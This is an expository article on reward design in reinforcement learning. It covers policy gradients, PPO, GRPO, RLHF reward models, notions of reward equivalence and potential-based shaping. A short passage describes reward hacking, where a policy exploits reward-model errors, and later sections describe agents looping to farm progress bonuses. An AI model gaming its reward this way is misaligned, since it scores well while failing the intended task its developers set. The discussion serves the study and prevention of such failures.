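# When two reward functions induce the same preferences but train differently

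## How a reward ranks behaviour and how it trains a policy

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. A designer writes a reward function or fits one to data, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to collect more reward on average. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to build game-playing programs and robot controllers. Developers of large language models use it to bring a model's answers closer to what people prefer and to improve its reasoning on problems with checkable answers.

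A reward function ranks behaviours and supplies the numbers from which the training algorithm computes each adjustment to the policy. Two reward functions may put all behaviours in the same order and still lead the same algorithm, from the same starting point, to learn at different speeds or to end up behaving differently. People who evaluate rewards tend to look at the ranking. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, note that benchmarks for the learned rewards used with language models focus mostly on accuracy, the share of pairs of answers that a reward puts in the right order.

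### A robot on six squares

A robot moves on a grid of two rows and three columns. It starts in the bottom left square, and a charger stands in the bottom right. The *state* describes the situation at a given moment, which here is just the robot's square. An *action* is a move up, down, left or right. The *transition* is the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. On this grid a move right always takes the robot one square to the right, but in general the rule may involve chance (a wheel might slip). Stepping onto the charger earns a reward of 10 and ends the run, and every other move earns 0.

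One complete run of states and actions is a *trajectory*. For a language model, a trajectory is a prompt with its full response. The *return* of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first move, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. In this example, γ is 0.9. The direct route along the bottom row takes two moves, so its return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The detour (up, along the top row, down onto the charger) takes four moves, so its return is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

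A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin on the starting square and takes the direct route on heads and the detour on tails. The expected return of this policy is the average of 9 and 7.29, which is 8.145. The *value function* of a policy gives the expected return from each state. Under the coin-toss policy, the value is 8.145 at the starting square, 10 at the square next to it on the bottom row, and 8.1 at the top left square, which is three moves from the charger.

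### Reading off the ranking

A reward function and a discount factor together determine how behaviours are ranked. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) illustrates this with a car. A safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0, and a crash has a return of −50. Ranking single trajectories by return gives the *trajectory ranking*. A policy that arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, which puts it below the safe drive and above the parked car. This ranking of policies by expected return is the *policy ordering*. It depends on the sizes of the returns as well as their order, because expected return averages them.

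That calculation involves no learning algorithm. In practice, many designers instead evaluate a reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. Muslimani and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation and that designers can tailor the reward to one algorithm or one configuration of the environment. A more basic problem is that if the trained car drives badly, the fault may lie in the ranking or in the learning, and the bad driving looks the same either way.

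### Turning rewards into updates

Training puts the same numbers to a different use. In a policy-gradient method, the family to which most of the algorithms discussed here belong, the policy is typically a neural network with adjustable parameters, and training repeats a short cycle:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Score the recorded behaviour with the reward.
3. Estimate for each action how much better it did than the policy's average from that state. This quantity is the action's *advantage*.
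4. Shift the parameters so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable.

In symbols, each recorded action contributes

change in parameters ∝ A × ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely, and A is the estimated advantage. For the coin-tossing robot, moving right from the start has an advantage of 9 − 8.145 = 0.855, and moving up has an advantage of −0.855. An update therefore biases the coin towards the direct route.

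Without subtracting the average, both moves would have positive returns, 9 and 7.29, and each run would raise the probability of whichever move the coin flip selected. The policy would come to favour the direct route only because its increases are somewhat larger. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows that subtracting any quantity that depends only on the state leaves the expected update unchanged. A well-chosen quantity removes much of the noise.

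The cycle is also more limited than the ranking, because updates come only from behaviour the policy has produced. If an untrained robot wanders for a hundred moves and never touches the charger, every reward in that run is zero. The reward function still ranks reaching the charger above wandering, but nothing in the recorded data reflects this, so a learner with no other information has no basis for favouring one move over another.

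### The critic and the temporal-difference error

An algorithm does not have the true value function, so it has to estimate advantages. Many algorithms train a second network for this, the *critic*, which predicts the expected future return from each state. Given a critic V, a single step is enough for an estimate:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

This is the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error, which is the reward plus the discounted prediction after the step, minus the prediction before it. (Potential-based shaping adds a difference of the same form to the reward itself, with any function of the state in place of V.) *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) shows that when the critic is exactly right, the expected TD error equals the advantage. In the grid, with the true values of the coin-toss policy,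 moving right from the start gives a TD error of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 8.145 = 0.855, which matches the advantage found earlier.

A critic that has barely begun to learn is another matter. Let it predict 0 everywhere, and let the robot take the direct route. The TD error of the first move is 0 and that of the second is 10, so the final step gets all the credit and the choice at the start gets none. Schulman and colleagues deal with this by adding in the later TD errors, shrunk by a decay factor λ (lambda):

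Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0, only the first term remains, and the first move still gets no credit. At λ = 1, the sum equals the observed return minus the critic's prediction, which gives the first move a credit of 9. This estimate is unbiased even if the critic is poor, but it is noisy because it depends on luck at every later step. Intermediate values accept some bias in exchange for less noise. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models, which would give the first move a credit of 8.55 on the grid.

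### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, combines this cycle with a brake. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several update steps on each batch of recorded behaviour. Plain policy-gradient methods handle this badly, because after a step or two the policy no longer matches the one that produced the recordings, and the updates can become destructively large. PPO computes the ratio ρ between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one, and maximises the average of

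min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" holds the ratio within the stated limits. With ε = 0.2, an action with a positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20 per cent, and an action with a negative advantage brings none once its probability has fallen by 20 per cent.

Clipping made a large difference on seven simulated robot tasks. With scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version without any clipping or penalty averaged −0.39. Both versions used the same rewards, so the rankings were also the same. *Learnability*, meaning how quickly and reliably training on a reward reaches good behaviour, therefore depends on the algorithm and the starting policy as well as the reward.

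With language models the critic is a burden. It is typically a network about as large as the policy, and it has little to learn from, since the score usually arrives only at the last token (a word or fragment of a word). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which does without a critic. The model answers the same question several times, 64 times in that work, and each response's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

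Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose one response in a group of four solves a maths problem and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. Training this way raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent.

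If all four responses fail, or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group contributes no gradient apart from any penalty term in the objective (*Rewarding the Unlikely*, 2025). The training set-up in that paper therefore keeps a buffer of samples with nonzero advantages and updates the model only when the buffer is full. The failed group is in the same position as the wandering robot, because the reward ranks a correct proof above an incorrect one but doesn't help training until the model produces a correct proof.

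### Rewards fitted to comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward to human judgments because a program cannot check whether a summary is helpful the way it can check the answer to a maths problem. Lambert lists three changes from classic reinforcement learning. A learned *reward model* replaces the environment's reward function. The prompt is the state and the entire response is one action, with no further state to move to. The reward model scores the response as a whole, so developers usually set γ to 1.

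To gather the data, annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard account of such choices, assumes that each response has a hidden score and that only the difference between the scores matters:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

When two responses have equal scores, annotators are equally likely to prefer either one. With a gap of 1, they prefer the higher-scoring response 73 per cent of the time, and with a gap of 3, they prefer it 95 per cent of the time. The reward model is usually a language model with a new output layer that yields a single number. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the recorded comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stress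 that such data can identify only differences in reward, since adding the same amount to every score does not change the probabilities.

The fitted scores thus contain more than a ranking. A wide gap between two scores shows that annotators chose consistently, which need not mean that one response was much better than the other. Liu and colleagues describe versions of the model in which a factor for the annotator's reliability multiplies the difference inside σ. So two teams of annotators with identical tastes, one careful and one hasty, would tend to produce reward models with the same ranking but different gaps. Rewards that rank responses the same way but score them differently are therefore likely to occur in ordinary practice.

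A reward model is also an approximation, and a policy that trains hard against it may drift into text that scores well only because the reward model is wrong there. This is one route to *reward hacking*, in which the training reward keeps rising while performance by the intended standard falls or stalls. The usual precaution is a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of a reference model π_ref, typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The objective becomes

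maximise the average of r(x, y) − β × KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and β sets the price. PPO implementations traditionally subtract the charge from the reward token by token, whereas *DeepSeekMath* puts it directly into the training loss so as to keep it out of the advantage calculation. According to Lambert, many developers who train reasoning models on checkable answers now switch it off entirely.

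Where the penalty is in force, the numbers in the reward matter even for a policy that has finished learning. Liu and colleagues give the optimum:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

If the reference model is equally likely to produce two responses and β is 1, a reward gap of 1 makes the optimal policy 2.7 times as likely to produce the better response as the other, and a gap of 3 makes it 20 times as likely. Both rewards rank the responses identically, but their optimal policies differ regardless of learning speed.

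### What a shared ranking leaves open

Two rewards that rank behaviours alike can still train different policies, even when the algorithm and starting policy are the same. This is because each update rule above uses the rewards' numerical values, not just their ranking, and combines them with a critic's predictions or a group's average. Razin and colleagues make a similar distinction for reward models. A model's accuracy depends only on how it orders responses, while *reward variance*, the spread of scores over the responses the current policy is likely to produce, depends on the distances between those scores. Besides the ranking, the trained policy may also depend on the estimates from which learning starts, the time horizon, a constant offset in the reward, its overall scale, and the spacing between the scores of different behaviours.

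## Four senses in which two rewards can agree

To call two rewards alike, one has to say what it is that they rank alike. Two rewards can share

- their *trajectory ranking*, the order of single trajectories by return;
- their *lottery preferences*, the order of lotteries over trajectories by expected return, a lottery being a list of trajectories with a probability for each;
- their *policy ordering*, the order of policies by expected return in a given environment and at a given discount factor;
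- their *optimal policies*, those with the highest expected return, again in a given environment and at a given discount factor.

Two rewards with the same trajectory ranking are *ranking-equivalent*, and two rewards with the same policy ordering are *ordering-equivalent*.

### A sure thing against a gamble

A robot stands at a fork. The left corridor always takes it to a small charger. The right corridor climbs a ramp where the wheels slip half the time. If they slip, the robot ends up in a ditch, and otherwise it reaches a large charger. Trajectory A ends in the ditch, B at the small charger and C at the large charger. One reward function, the 10-point reward, gives A, B and C returns of 0, 6 and 10. Another, the 20-point reward, gives them returns of 0, 6 and 20.

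Both rewards rank C above B and B above A. Going left always yields B, which has a return of 6 under either reward. Going right yields A or C with equal probability, so its expected return is 5 under the 10-point reward and 10 under the 20-point reward. A policy that goes right with probability p therefore has an expected return of 6 − p under the 10-point reward and 6 + 4p under the 20-point reward. As p increases, expected return falls under the first reward and rises under the second. The two rewards therefore rank every pair of policies in opposite orders and have different optimal policies, even though they rank every pair of trajectories the same way.

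What the ranking leaves out is how far B lies between A and C. Suppose an engineer can adjust the grip on the ramp. Under the 10-point reward, the gamble matches B once the robot reaches C 60 per cent of the time. Under the 20-point reward, 30 per cent is enough. In general, writing G for the return, the break-even probability is

(G(B) − G(A)) / (G(C) − G(A))

Multiplying all returns by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, does not change this fraction. Returns of 3, 15 and 23 therefore express the same lottery preferences as 0, 6 and 10. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's well-known result that no other change to the returns preserves every preference over lotteries.

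The policy orderings can also differ without a slippery ramp. Let A, B and C be three responses to one prompt. A language model sets the probabilities itself, so under both rewards the best policy is to give C every time. But the 10-point reward ranks "always B" above a policy that gives A and C half the time each, and the 20-point reward ranks it below. Policies in the middle of training are mixtures like this. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers only deterministic policies. The two rewards order those policies the same way, because three responses to one prompt allow only three deterministic policies, and their order is the trajectory ranking.

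### Which relation implies which

Two rewards with the same lottery preferences have the same trajectory ranking, because a single trajectory can be treated as a lottery that gives it probability 1. They also have the same policy ordering, because running a policy in an environment produces a lottery over trajectories. Two rewards with the same policy ordering have the same optimal policies, because the optimal policies are the ones ranked highest.

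No other implication holds in every environment. At the fork, two rewards rank trajectories the same way but order policies differently and have different optimal policies. Ordering-equivalent rewards may also rank some trajectories differently, if those trajectories differ only in their starting state or in the outcomes of random transitions. With a single starting state and deterministic transitions, ordering-equivalent rewards must rank trajectories the same way, so ordering-equivalence is stricter than sharing a trajectory ranking.

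Knowing that two rewards have the same optimal policies tells us very little about how they rank the other policies. Abel and colleagues describe a small grid with a goal on one square and fire on another. If the task is just to reach the goal as quickly as possible, it doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still at the start. In the three-response example, returns of 6, 0 and 10 have the same optimum as 0, 6 and 10, but the order of A and B is reversed.

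Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which changes to a reward keep the same actions optimal. The designer can assign each state s any value ψ(s). The reward plus γψ(next state) must then average exactly ψ(s) for the actions that were optimal before, and less than ψ(s) for all the others. The designer chooses how much less, so a bad action can be slightly worse than the best one or far worse. Since reinforcement learning in practice often stops short of a globally optimal policy, Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole policy ordering.

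### The policy-ordering theorem

Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) consider environments with finitely many states and actions in which every state is reachable. They prove that two rewards have the same policy ordering in such an environment if and only if one can be turned into the other by potential-based shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution, in any combination and any order.

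*Potential-based shaping* uses a potential Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, so every trajectory from a given start loses the same amount of return. Potentials may differ between starting states, which can change how trajectories with different starts rank against each other. The policy ordering stays the same because a policy has no influence over where it starts (or, for a language model, which prompt it receives). In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward is also shaping, with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

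*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

*S′-redistribution* is less familiar. S′ stands for the next state while it is still a matter of chance. The change may alter how the reward depends on where an action happens to lead, as long as the average for each state and action stays fixed:

E[ R₂(s, a, S′) ] = E[ R₁(s, a, S′) ]

Suppose a move to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. One reward function gives 1 for every attempt, and another gives 1.25 for a success and 0 for a failure. Since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, every policy has the same expected return under both. However, the two functions can rank single trajectories differently. If the run ends after this move, success and failure tie under the first, while success ranks higher under the second. The two functions also induce different preferences over lotteries, because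 the possible lotteries include one in which the move always succeeds, even though no policy can produce it.

Two reward functions can order policies the same way and still lead to different training. For example, suppose an action that always gives a reward of 1 is changed to give 1,000 in a next state that has probability 0.001, and nothing otherwise. The expected reward is still 1, so the ordering of policies doesn't change. But a learner that tries the action 100 times now has about a 90 per cent chance of recording only zeros.

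### Why no other change works

The full proof is in a later and much longer paper, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It starts from a different description of a policy. For every transition (s, a, s′), add up the probabilities that the policy makes this transition at step 0, at step 1, at step 2 and so on, each discounted by the appropriate power of γ. The resulting list of numbers, one per transition, is the policy's *occupancy measure* η. The expected return J is then a plain weighted sum:

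J(π) = Σ η(s, a, s′) × R(s, a, s′)

The environment and the policy determine η, and the reward only supplies the weights, so expected return is linear in η.

If occupancy measures are points on a map and expected return is the height above each point, the heights form a tilted plane with straight, parallel contour lines, because expected return is linear in the occupancy measure. Two such planes order the points the same way only if their contours run in the same direction and they rise towards the same side. One plane is then a stretched and shifted copy of the other, so J₂ = aJ₁ + b for some positive a. Squaring positive returns would also preserve their order, but it would curve the plane, and no reward can produce a curved surface.

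Positive scaling supplies the factor a and shaping supplies the constant b. The remaining step is to find every change to a reward that leaves all expected returns the same, which Skalse and Abate do by counting dimensions. With six states, four actions and no terminal state, a reward function is a table of 6 × 4 × 6 = 144 numbers. The occupancy measures span 6 × 3 + 1 = 19 dimensions, so there are 144 − 19 = 125 independent ways to change the table without changing any policy's expected return. S′-redistribution provides 120 of them, five for each of the 24 pairs of state and action. Shaping provides the other five, one for each state less one because the potential must average zero over the starting states. Every change that preserves all expected returns is therefore a combination of S′-redistribution and shaping.

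### When the environment changes

S′-redistribution keeps an average fixed, and that average depends on the transition probabilities. In the earlier example, the robot's move to the right succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the run ends after one action. If another action earns 0.9 for certain, moving right is optimal under both the flat reward and the redistributed one, because it is worth 1 under each. If a wet floor then lowers the success rate to 50 per cent, the attempt is still worth 1 under the flat reward, but it is worth only 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625 under the redistributed reward, which is less than 0.9. The two rewards now have different optimal policies, even though neither reward has changed.

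Skalse and colleagues prove that this discrepancy can be arbitrarily large. For every state and action whose transition probabilities change, some redistribution keeps the average reward the same under the old probabilities and gives any chosen average under the new ones. For example, a reward of about 68.3 for a success and −268.3 for a slip averages 1 on the dry floor and −100 on the wet one. This is a serious problem for developers who fit a reward in a simulator and then use it on a physical robot, whose dynamics differ slightly. If their data cannot rule out S′-redistribution, the fitted reward may be correct in the simulator but arbitrarily wrong on the robot.

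Potential-based shaping does not have this weakness, because the added terms cancel along each trajectory, however probable it is. Positive scaling does not have it either. Rewards that differ only in these two ways remain ordering-equivalent under any transition probabilities, provided the discount factor stays the same. (A shaping term built for γ = 0.9 is not a shaping term at γ = 0.99.) Skalse and Abate point out that if two rewards order policies alike for one distribution of starting states, they do so for all of them, given their assumption that every state is reachable.

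Many designers write rewards that don't depend on the next state, and S′-redistribution then does not apply. Such rewards can still depend on the environment if they include shaping. A designer who wants to use shaping but can only reward states and actions would naturally replace Φ(s′) with its average over the possible next states, and that average is correct for only one set of transition probabilities.

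### The deterministic case

In a deterministic environment, each action in a given state has one possible outcome, so S′-redistribution can change only the rewards for transitions that never occur. Text generation is deterministic in this sense, since the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token.

Memarian, Goo and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments*, prove that in a deterministic environment two rewards that rank all trajectories the same way have the same optimal policies. This is because the value of an action, assuming optimal play afterwards, equals the return of the best trajectory that begins with it, so the ranking is enough to identify the best action. At the fork with the slippery ramp, by contrast, the value of going right is an average of two returns, and a ranking does not determine how that average compares with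 a third return.

The theorem requires agreement about trajectories from every state, including states that no optimal policy visits. Agreement about complete runs from the start would determine only what to do along the best run. The theorem also does not determine how suboptimal policies are ranked, as the three responses to one prompt illustrate. It applies only to policies that maximise expected return, so it does not cover training under a KL penalty, where the gaps between scores help determine the optimum.

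Memarian and colleagues used the result to justify replacing a reward that is hard to learn from. In six simulated locomotion tasks, they delivered the reward as a lump sum every 20 steps. Their method ranks the recorded trajectories by this delayed reward and trains a network to give a reward at every step, so that the returns reproduce the ranking. It alternates between training this network and training the policy on the network's reward. Averaged over five runs, soft actor-critic learned faster with this method than with the delayed reward in all six tasks. In five of them, its performance with this method was about as good as with the original step-by-step reward, or better.

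The experiment held the trajectory ranking fixed, but only approximately, because the network learns from sampled pairs of recorded trajectories. Memarian and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions of their theorem did not strictly hold. The results are good evidence that rewards that rank trajectories in roughly the same way can differ a great deal in how easy they are to learn from, but much weaker evidence that the optimal policies stayed the same.

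### What comparisons and demonstrations leave open

Anyone who fits a reward to data also needs to know which rewards would fit equally well, even with unlimited data. If more than one would, the reward is *partially identifiable*. The table below summarises what Skalse and colleagues found for several kinds of data. It omits changes to the reward on transitions that never occur, and "common shaping" means shaping with the same potential in all starting states.

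| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that fit equally well | Policy ordering determined? |
|---|---|---|
| Return of each full trajectory | Shaping with zero potential at the start | Yes |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of full trajectories | Common shaping | Yes |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of fragments, down to single steps | None | Yes |
| Choices between lotteries over trajectories | Common shaping, positive scaling | Yes |
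| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | Common shaping, positive scaling and, in some environments, others | Not in general |
| The full set of optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | No |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Shaping, S′-redistribution | Yes, for the original transition probabilities |

An annotator who never makes a mistake picks C over B and B over A every time, whether the true reward is the 10-point or the 20-point one, so repeating the comparisons yields nothing new. Comparing fragments of different lengths sometimes helps. If an environment has a single state and two actions, worth 1 and 1 + γ, then taking the better action once ties with taking the other action twice in a row, which fixes the ratio between the two actions' rewards. In other environments, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at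 zero would fit the comparisons equally well. Skalse and colleagues conclude that noiseless comparisons are in general not enough to find an optimal policy when the environment involves chance.

Mistakes make comparisons more informative, provided that they follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the annotator's reliability factor, which multiplies the difference in returns, is 0.1. The annotator prefers B to A 65 per cent of the time under either reward, but prefers C to B 60 per cent of the time under the 10-point reward and 80 per cent under the 20-point reward. We can therefore infer the size of the gap between returns from the frequency of mistakes. If the reliability factor is unknown, the data determine only its product with the returns. The scale of the reward is then unknown too, but it doesn't affect the policy ordering.

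As Skalse and colleagues stress, this depends heavily on the form of the noise and on having enough repetitions to estimate each probability. Many other kinds of noise would not reveal the gaps. The Bradley-Terry model would also recover them incorrectly if annotators were more careful with some pairs than with others. Language model developers usually compare responses to the same prompt, which leaves a separate offset undetermined for each prompt.

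Similarly, a demonstrator who always acts optimally gives response C every time under both the 10-point and the 20-point reward, so the demonstrations can't be used to tell the two rewards apart. A *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × advantage), where the advantage assumes optimal play afterwards. With β = 0.1, this demonstrator gives C about 1.5 times as often as B under the 10-point reward and about 4 times as often under the 20-point reward. Boltzmann-rational demonstrations therefore determine the reward up to shaping and S′-redistribution, neither of which affects the policy ordering in the environment where the demonstrations took place.

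Human demonstrators do not fit the formula exactly. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that very mild errors in the assumed model of the demonstrator can lead to very large errors in the fitted reward. Their measure of reward error is zero exactly when the fitted and true rewards order policies the same way.

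## Potential-based shaping: the proof and its conditions

Designers usually add potential-based shaping to a reward because the original reward comes too late or too rarely to guide learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed it as a form of guidance that cannot change which policies are best. Written on its own, the term added to each reward is

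F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A robot trained with this term receives γΦ(s′) when it arrives in s′ and loses Φ(s′) when it leaves one step later. Discounted to the start of the run, the two amounts are equal, so the robot gains nothing by passing through a state with a high potential.

### A chain of three states

Suppose a robot starts in s₀ and reaches a goal by moving right through s₁ and s₂. It can also move left or wait. Entering the goal earns 1 and ends the run, every other move earns 0, and γ is 0.9. If the robot always moves right, the values of the three states are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Let each state's potential be this optimal value, and let the goal's potential be 0.

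| Move | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ to s₁ | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 | 0 |
| s₁ to s₂ | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| s₂ to goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Wait at s₀ | 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081 | −0.081 |
| s₁ back to s₀ | 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 | −0.171 |

Under the original reward, a robot that waits once at the start and then goes straight to the goal has a return of 0.729 instead of 0.81. This loss of 0.081 appears only when the run ends. Under the shaped reward, which ranks all policies in the same order, the robot loses the 0.081 as soon as it waits.

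The best possible potential is the optimal value function. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, notes that this choice makes the optimal value of every state zero after shaping, which would make learning easy. A designer who already knew the optimal values would have little need to train anything, so in practice the potential is a guess at them. In one of the 1999 paper's test grids, each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and every step gives a reward of −1, so the guess was the negative of the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. A bad guess can slow learning, but it does not change how policies are ranked.

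### Why the added terms cancel

Take any run through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The discounted sum of the shaping terms is

Σ γᵗF(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) = [γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) + … + γᵀΦ(s_T)] − [Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) + … + γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)]

Every potential between the first state and the last appears once in each bracket, so the sum collapses, or telescopes, to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

On the chain, the direct run has shaping terms of 0, 0 and −1, whose discounted sum is −0.81. The run with one wait has terms of −0.081, 0, 0 and −1, whose discounted sum is −0.081 − 0.729 = −0.81. Both sums equal minus the potential of s₀.

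The end term γᵀΦ(s_T) is zero if the run ends in a state with zero potential. If the run never ends, the term shrinks to zero as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In either case, shaping lowers the return of every run from s₀ by exactly Φ(s₀). Every policy's expected return therefore falls by the same amount, the average potential of the starting states, so the policy ordering stays the same.

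The argument does not depend on how the policy chooses its actions or on what information it has. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) rely on this in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, where they compute the potential from the full map of a grid but train an agent that sees only a small patch of it.

### The shift in action values

Shaping also has a simple effect on the value of each action. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward and everything after it:

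Q\*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max( Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

The first three terms inside the expectation are the shaped reward. The equation is therefore the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q\* − Φ in place of Q\*. Since that equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, the optimal action values under the shaped reward are

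Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s)

The shift depends on the state but not the action, so it cannot change which action is best or by how much. At s₀ on the chain, moving right is originally worth 0.81 and waiting 0.729. After shaping, they are worth 0 and −0.081, so the gap is still 0.081.

As Klassen points out, the same identity holds for the action values of any fixed policy, and state values also fall by Φ(s), so advantages do not change. An algorithm that knew the true advantages would make the same updates with or without shaping. Differences in training come from the estimates an algorithm has to use instead.

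### A bonus for progress alone

A more obvious way to guide a robot is to reward each step towards the goal and ignore each step away from it. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm tried this with a simulated bicycle. The learner drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it was rewarded while heading towards the goal and was not penalised while heading away.

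Ng and colleagues studied this case, and Klassen simplifies it to a few states with no discounting. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal. A move forward then gives 2 and a move back gives −1, for a total of 1. A bicycle that keeps going back and forth therefore eventually collects more reward than the goal gives. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each state toward the goal, a move back gives −4. The pair of moves then totals −2, the same as without the bonus.

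Khabibullaev and Dandekar prove the general case for the bonus max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)). The potential returns to its starting value around any closed loop, so its total rise equals its total fall. The bonus counts only the rises, so every loop on which the potential varies gives a positive total bonus. In their grid, moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including the turns. At a discount factor of 0.99, repeating this forever gives a discounted total of up to about 2.0, while the reward for reaching the goal is at most 1.

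PPO agents trained with the progress-only bonus failed to learn the task in all 20 runs, ten on each of two grids. The trained policies moved in loops in nearly every test episode. When the same distances were used to define a potential-based bonus, agents learned the task in all ten runs on one grid and in seven of ten on the other. Because the progress-only bonus can change the optimal policy, its failures are evidence about training on a changed objective, not about differences between ordering-equivalent rewards.

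In a review of the field, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses that potential-based shaping can also reward individual steps of a loop. If we lower the three potentials on the chain by 1, to −0.19, −0.1 and 0, and keep the goal at 0, each step of waiting at s₀ gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−0.19) + 0.19 = 0.019. Over an infinite wait, these rewards add up to 0.019 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.19, the same shaping total as a direct run, but the robot never gets the reward at the goal.

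Language models can also write reward code, and their bonuses need not be potential-based. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) note this about the bonuses in their own experiments in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. A one-time bonus for a milestone, such as picking up a key, cannot accumulate, but it can still change which trajectories rank higher. A bonus at every step is riskier because it can make prolonging an episode more rewarding than finishing it.

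### The converse

Some bonuses that are not potential-based are still harmless in a particular environment. Suppose the robot on the chain gets 0.1 for every move right and no penalty for moving left. At s₂, entering the goal is worth 1.1, while pacing between s₂ and s₁ forever is worth about 0.47, so going to the goal remains optimal. If the goal's reward were only 0.2, entering it would be worth 0.3, and pacing would be better. The designer therefore needs to know the goal's reward to tell whether the bonus is safe.

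Suppose a fixed bonus depends only on the current transition and does not have the potential-based form. Ng and colleagues prove that there are some transition probabilities and some reward function for which adding this bonus changes the optimal policy. A designer who knows nothing about the environment therefore can't be sure that such a bonus will leave the optimal policy unchanged.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short argument that explains part of the reason. The argument fixes the transition probabilities and requires a bonus to preserve the optimal policies under every reward. One such reward is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Every policy must then remain optimal when the bonus is the only reward, so all policies must collect the same expected total from it. Adding the bonus to any other reward shifts every policy's expected return by that total, which leaves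 the policy ordering unchanged. Preserving the optimal policies and preserving the policy ordering are therefore the same requirement for a bonus that has to work with every reward, although they differ greatly when the reward is known.

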